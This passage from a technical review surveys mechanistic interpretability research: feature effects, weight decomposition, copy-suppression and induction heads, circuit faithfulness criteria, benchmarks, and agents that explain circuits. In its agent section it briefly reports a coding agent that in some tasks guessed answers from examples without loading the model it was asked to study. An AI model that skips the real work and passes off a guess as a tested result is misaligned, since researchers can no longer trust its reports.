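A single feature's effects can vary greatly between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted each feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They used three sparse autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2 2B. Of the 10,632 features that had enough data and were associated with facts about cities and countries, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of the features, depending on the autoencoder,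 had effects that varied along a few directions.

Among 239 features selected for tasks such as copying a word or following a rule from the prompt (counting a feature once for each task), only three had a consistent direction. Still, deleting nine of these features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while deleting similar random features left it at 94%. Hoang and colleagues note that a feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect can't be a fixed list of words. A useful description would be that the feature is active during copying and promotes whichever word the model is copying. The counts depend on the study's thresholds for consistency, and other layers or larger models may give different results.

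### Splitting the weights into parts

Transcoders describe a model through a substitute with a different structure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part c has one read direction, v_c, and one write direction, u_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

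A second network estimates how important each part is at each token position, from g = 0 for unused to g = 1 for essential. Training then multiplies each part by a number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output, so essential parts stay intact while unused ones can be scaled anywhere from 0 to 1. Some multipliers are random, and others are adversarial, chosen by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties favour using few parts on each input and using each part rarely.

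The adversary chooses which unused parts to remove, because removing them all at once is too easy a test. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so they might both seem unused, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Testing with an adversary also rules out a decomposition that has a separate part for every training sentence, because those parts would interfere with each other when the adversary switched several on.

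The test still can't distinguish two signals that always agree. In the three-number example, the reader's weights, (2, 0, 4), could be split into (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 4). The second part contributes zero on every natural sentence, so the adversary can't use it, and the first part seems to read h2. But the parts have to add up to the real weights, so a researcher who looks at both can see that the weights on h2 cancel, a clue that a transcoder doesn't provide.

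Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts. The model used about 10,000 of these overall and an average of 205 at each position. Keeping only the parts with some importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition withstood only a weak adversary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps, but 25 after 160 steps.

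They then compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. For the same number of active units, their parts gave a lower loss under all three ways of counting units. However, they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When the objectives matched, the parts no longer had a clear advantage, though the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for. A more robust difference is that the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available eightfold, while larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

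The method also works on attention matrices, where most parts span several heads. One query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and deleting the query part greatly reduced this attention. A single head may therefore be the wrong unit for describing what the model reads.

### Small graphs and complete explanations

On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts responsible, once without an adversary and once with one:

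| Search | Parts found | "her" with only these parts | "her" when an adversary removes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two routes. One carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and promotes pronouns. By themselves, the six parts predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, because the small graph leaves out parts that favour other words. The adversarial result shows that the omitted parts matter too. The researchers suspect that the same problem affects much of the work that looks for small sets of components sufficient for a task.

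The number 150 isn't firm either. A strong enough adversary can combine small, accidental effects of parts unrelated to the sentence, so requiring complete robustness would exclude some reasonable explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness to require.

They also argue that explaining an attribution graph, including one of their own, doesn't explain the network's computation. An edge gives the strength of one node's influence on another for a single input, but not the function that connects them. In the "cups" example, the edge of 1.2 doesn't show how the head computed its attention weight of 0.5 or what that weight would be in another sentence.

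The objection applies less strictly to Anthropic's graphs, because the frozen replacement behind them can compute the output. But the replacement uses attention weights, divisors and errors saved from the original model's run on the same prompt, so each new prompt requires running the original again. A full explanation would have to replace those saved values with rules for computing them. Such rules would have to come from the nonlinear steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how their parts interact there.

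## Assigning a function to a component and testing the assignment

A claim about which operation a component performs is a role claim, and it needs its own evidence. Showing that the component matters for a behaviour, or that it carries information later components use, doesn't establish what it does with that information.

Evidence that a component matters can suggest the wrong role for it. Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing also disrupts the regions that receive that region's signals, so the immediate effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does.

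Even if every swap gives the predicted result, the swaps may not show which function the reader computes. Suppose the reader in the three-number example computed 2·h1³ instead of 2·h1 (leaving h3 aside). On natural sentences h1 is always +1 or −1, so the two readers give the same output on every sentence and after every swap between sentences. They differ only at other values, such as h1 = 0.5, where 2·h1³ is 0.25 and 2·h1 is 1. A claim about a component's role therefore has to state which inputs it covers.

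### How induction heads got their role

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. They gave models inputs in which a sequence of random tokens appeared twice, so that knowledge of ordinary language couldn't help. A head's prefix-matching score is the attention it gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Its copying score measures whether its value and output matrices raise the logit of the token it attends to. An induction head needs a high score on both, because a head can attend to the right token and still make that token less likely.

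The researchers then connected the operation these scores describe to in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is late in a text than near the start. In small models without MLPs, deleting the induction heads removed most of this advantage. The two were also linked during training. Models with at least two layers went through a short period in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models, in which no earlier head can supply the previous token, had no such period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that keys could include the previous token, one-layer models went through it too.

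That last experiment is the most convincing because it changes whether the operation is possible, and the behaviour changes accordingly. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The assigned role also doesn't cover everything these heads do. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the output of induction heads as a sign that a name is repeated and as a pointer to its first position, not as a prediction of the next word.

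### A role precise enough to simulate

McDougall and colleagues describe the role of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small as copy suppression, in which the head attends to an earlier occurrence of a word that the model is already predicting and lowers that word's logit. They defined this role precisely enough to substitute it for the head and score the result.

The researchers first examined the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if its query contained only the prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token. The match was weaker when the query contained a token's embedding instead of its prediction, which suggests that the head does not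 simply match similar vectors. Simple matching could have explained the result because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them.

The simulation keeps only what the role allows. At each position, the researchers kept the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each token they kept, they used only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. The score is

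effect explained = 1 − D_role / D_mean

D_role is the average KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the simulated head. D_mean is the divergence when the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced by its average. On ordinary web text the score was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where deleting the head changed the output most, the role explained 88.1%.

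This is an unusually strong result for a claim about a component's role, because it covers ordinary text and quantifies what the claim leaves out. The simulation still uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't completely replace the head. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word or how strongly.

Studying head 10.7 on a wider range of text changed the function assigned to it. On the indirect-object task, the head lowers the logit of the correct name, and Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes. Across ordinary text, it mostly prevents bad repetitions.

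### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. In these criteria, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is any set of components in the circuit. C∖K is the circuit without K. They run the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output.

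| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every K |
| Minimality | for every component v in C, some K without v makes \|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)\| large |

The sets K are needed because components can be redundant. Suppose either of two components, A or B, can produce a logit difference of 1 alone. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But when K contains just A, removing K drops the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the full model still gets 1 from B, so the circuit is incomplete. In a circuit containing both components, removing A alone changes nothing, so A looks superfluous unless B is also removed.

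The indirect-object circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference but fails the hardest completeness tests, in which researchers search for the set of components K whose removal from both circuit and model makes the two differ most. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests based on similar criteria to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model passed, while those discovered in trained language models met the criteria to varying degrees.

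Minimality can be the hardest criterion to satisfy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 heads preserve about 60% of the behaviour. A larger set of 189 heads does better than the intact model, presumably because it leaves out heads that work against the answer. Both sets are much larger than the few components that "circuit" usually suggests.

None of these criteria tests what the components do. A circuit could pass all of them with every head mislabelled. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is stricter because it turns the whole hypothesis, roles included, into a set of replacements that shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher claims that an induction head's key at "Potter" depends only on the previous token, "Harry". The researcher replaces that key with one from an unrelated text in which "Harry" is also the previous token. Everything that the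 hypothesis calls irrelevant gets its value from a random text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss when the model's predictions come from other texts chosen at random. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same idea in their test of induction heads, in which the usual account scored only 28.2%.

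In the three-number example, scrubbing tests the claim that the verb depends only on h2 by giving h1 a value from a random sentence. The verb is then often wrong, so the claim fails. The correct claim, that only h1 matters, recovers all of the loss. The claim that both matter does too, because scrubbing then replaces h1 and h2 only with values from sentences of the same grammatical number. The method can refute a claim that something is irrelevant but not a claim that something is relevant, so a hypothesis that every detail matters always passes.

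### Scores depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. Researchers have to choose the size of the components, whether to cut components or the connections between them, which replacement value to use and at which token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit. Changing these choices often changed a published circuit's faithfulness score significantly.

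Even a circuit that contains nothing at all can get different scores. On a plural sentence in the three-number example, mean ablation of h1 left half of the normal logit difference, while zero ablation left none. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) deals with this particular problem by subtracting the empty circuit's score:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the metric, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The subtraction doesn't make different ablations equivalent. A circuit tested with averages over similar prompts still only has to supply what differs between those prompts. In that sense, as Miller and colleagues put it, the ablation partly defines the task.

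Restoring clean states in the circuit during an altered run is a weaker test than altering everything outside the circuit during a clean run. When researchers restore a component, its output also reaches later components outside the circuit, and these may help restore the model's original behavior.

### What the benchmark measures

*MIB* fixes the prompts, the altered prompts and the metrics so that researchers can compare methods. It has one set of tests for finding circuits and another for finding variables, with tasks that include the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits, it calculates f at many sizes and reports two numbers:

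CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk,  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR is the average faithfulness, and a higher value means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. If every circuit had f = 2, CPR would be 2, twice as high as for perfect copies of the model, and CMD would be 1.

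Variants of attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep did best on circuits. Distributed alignment search did best on variables, where sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the state's ordinary dimensions.

A separate test uses a model trained to perform the indirect-object task through a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the later results below, which compare four versions of attribution patching for connections. The AUROC measures how well each version separates the connections in the known circuit from the others.

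| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Average replacements | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Replacements from altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| The same, gradients averaged over states | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Average replacements give by far the worst CMD of the four methods, but they rank the known connections better than two methods with nearly perfect CMD. The two results come from different models, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that a faithful circuit may not be the true one.

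Combining several methods gave the best CPR in the shared task, up to 2.43 on GPT-2 small. Circuits with that score prefer the right name about two and a half times as strongly as the model does, so they describe the model poorly. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found the same problem with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns its scores on the benchmark. Matryoshka attribution's higher CPR came mostly from overshooting the model in this way. Its CMD averaged about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.24 for the new method in *Slaying the Hydra*.

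*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that oppose the answer, because including those components in small circuits lowers f.

Arad and colleagues report that adding nonlinear steps to the training of distributed alignment search, a method for locating variables, raised its accuracy on facts about cities in Llama 3.1 from 58–75% to 70–84%. The simpler of two nonlinear versions did about as well as the more flexible one, but it didn't help with the carried digit in addition problems. The researchers call for more controls because a sufficiently flexible map can find a variable that the model doesn't have. The benchmark scores methods on locating things in a model, but it doesn't score descriptions of what components do.

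### Necessary, decodable and reversible, but not transferable

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether the usual evidence about attention heads supports claims about the operations they carry. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with prompts involving arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or clock times.

Quirke collected three kinds of evidence:

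- **Necessity.** Setting a head's output to zero had to harm one type of prompt more than any other. With a sixth type, factual recall, as a control, there were 18 combinations of model and prompt type, and 13 had a clearly selective set of five heads.
- **Decodability.** Simple linear probes on these sets identified the type of prompt with 76–93% accuracy. One head in Llama distinguished between questions about digits with 92% accuracy.
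- **Reversibility.** After deleting a head, Quirke restored its normal output either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's tokens, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.

In the transfer test, Quirke copied a head's output from a prompt that requires one operation, such as adding hours to a time, into a matched prompt that requires the opposite. If the head carries the instruction to add, the copy should make the model more likely to output the sum. In one control, both prompts require the same operation, and in another, they require different operations but have the same answer. If copying has as large an effect in a control, the head is moving something other than the operation.

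| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (same operation: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Without the control, the Qwen head's transfer would seem to succeed. But a source prompt with the same operation raises the score even more, and the scores of irrelevant answers also rise. The head carries broad information about the prompt rather than "add". In the main comparison, damage to eight heads or sets of heads could be repaired at the prompt's tokens, and all eight failed the transfer test.

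Another head in Qwen, 23.12, seems to support the answer once the model has worked it out, though it could be mistaken for an arithmetic head because deleting it harms arithmetic. Restoring it at the prompt's tokens repairs only 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repairs all of it. In a larger test, deleting it lowered accuracy about as much on other prompts (10.0 percentage points) as on arithmetic (9.2).

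These results cast doubt on labels such as "the addition head" when the labels rest only on deletion, probing and repair. They don't refute copy suppression or induction, which are also supported by direct tests of what the heads attend to and write. They also don't show that these models contain no transferable instruction. Variengien and Winsor moved a question from one prompt to another by copying the whole state at the last token, whereas Quirke moved only selected heads. Qwen's head 0.0 is in the first layer, so later layers could still read the word for subtraction from the other parts of the state after the swap.

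Quirke's sensitivity checks show that the method can detect a transferable operation in some settings, but they leave the same gap: nobody has shown that it could have done so for the heads that failed. A known function vector, a direction that represents a task, raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% on prompts that didn't specify the task. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar edit did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs had produced a compact state to edit.

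### Several circuits for one behaviour

A claim about a component's role usually assumes a single mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue against this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can perform a task when all other connections are set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier searches.

Two of the resulting circuits for the indirect-object task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Both were 100% accurate, which means only that the right name always scored higher than the wrong one. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by 5–11%. Across 20 searches on the indirect-object task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

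The 11 shared connections suggest that these overlaps are meaningful, although Chen and colleagues consider them negligible. The circuits contained about 3% of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, so three random sets of that size would share about one connection and 20 would share none. The 11 connections alone were more than 90% accurate. Some overlap is inevitable because every working circuit has to link the input to the output, but these circuits seem to share a small core to which many different connections can be added.

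From that core, the researchers extracted a circuit with only three connections that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the correct answer's logit, but its weights suggest why the circuit succeeds. With its queries and keys cut off, the head attends equally to every token, so it should suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher logit.

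The example weakens the conclusion that all these circuits are equally valid accounts of how the model works, because a circuit can be sufficient when everything else is set to zero without being what the model relies on. The circuits also differ partly because the measure of success is easy to satisfy. With another search method, edge pruning, circuits from different runs overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to produce the right name, but by at least 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

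Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who runs one search and calls the outcome *the* circuit. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from other search methods by changing the order in which the method checked the heads, or just the names in the prompts.

One defence is that roles may stay the same even when the components that perform them change. Hu and colleagues cite *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) as part of the evidence for this, reporting that a circuit's algorithm stays relatively consistent over training and between models of different sizes, even when different heads come to perform its steps. This supports stating findings in terms of roles, but it doesn't fully answer Chen and colleagues, whose circuits coexist in the same model at the same time. To answer them, someone would need to assign roles within both of their large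 circuits and show that the roles match, and the three-connection circuit suggests that roles won't always match.

### Language models that propose and test roles

Assigning roles takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 small transformers with known circuits and 163 labelled components. The paper's agent observes a component, proposes a role, writes and runs code to test it, and revises the role up to three times if the test fails.

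| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Correct description of the task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common would score 44%. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the scores are probably out of date, and the kinds of failure are more informative. The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but their tests were often incomplete or didn't run. One agent proposed that an MLP detected spam by combining features from earlier tokens, then planned to replace the MLP's output and delete a neuron to see if performance fell. That could show that the MLP matters, but it wouldn't test whether the MLP combines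 features from earlier tokens.

Skipping the tests lowered the accuracy of task descriptions by only 1 to 14 percentage points, so a correct description is weak evidence that an agent has tested it. Claude Code, a general coding agent, intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 tasks when Khan and colleagues gave it the same benchmark. In four of the others, it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model.

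They also tried the agents on ten components of an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at describing tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it took a correlation between a component's state and the answer as evidence that the component caused the answer.

### What a role claim should pass

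Hu and colleagues set out five principles for moving from an observation to a mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of object, such as a head or a feature, as a hypothesis. They should then establish whether the network uses the information they found, which role the component plays, how the roles depend on each other, and what stays the same when the conditions or the model change. If the last step shows that the original object was the wrong one, the process starts again. Hu and colleagues warn that, under all five principles, every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

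Finding out how components work together takes separate experiments from finding out what each one does. In mice preparing a movement, both halves of a motor region hold activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover. Each half can therefore restore the other, which the experimenters would not have learned from recording either half alone.

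Together with the failures above, these principles suggest a short protocol:

1. State what the component reads, what it computes and what it writes, for which inputs, along with a rival role that predicts something different.
2. Change only the information in question, using values from natural inputs, and check both what should change and what shouldn't.
3. Compare the effect with controls that keep the operation, the answer or the size of the edit the same. Qwen's time-arithmetic head fails here.
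4. Replace the component with a simulation of its role and report how much of its effect remains, as with the 76.9% for head 10.7.
5. Repeat the tests with another kind of ablation, a metric that covers the whole output, and texts that played no part in finding the role.
6. Test the proposed links to other components, and search for different components that could do the same job.
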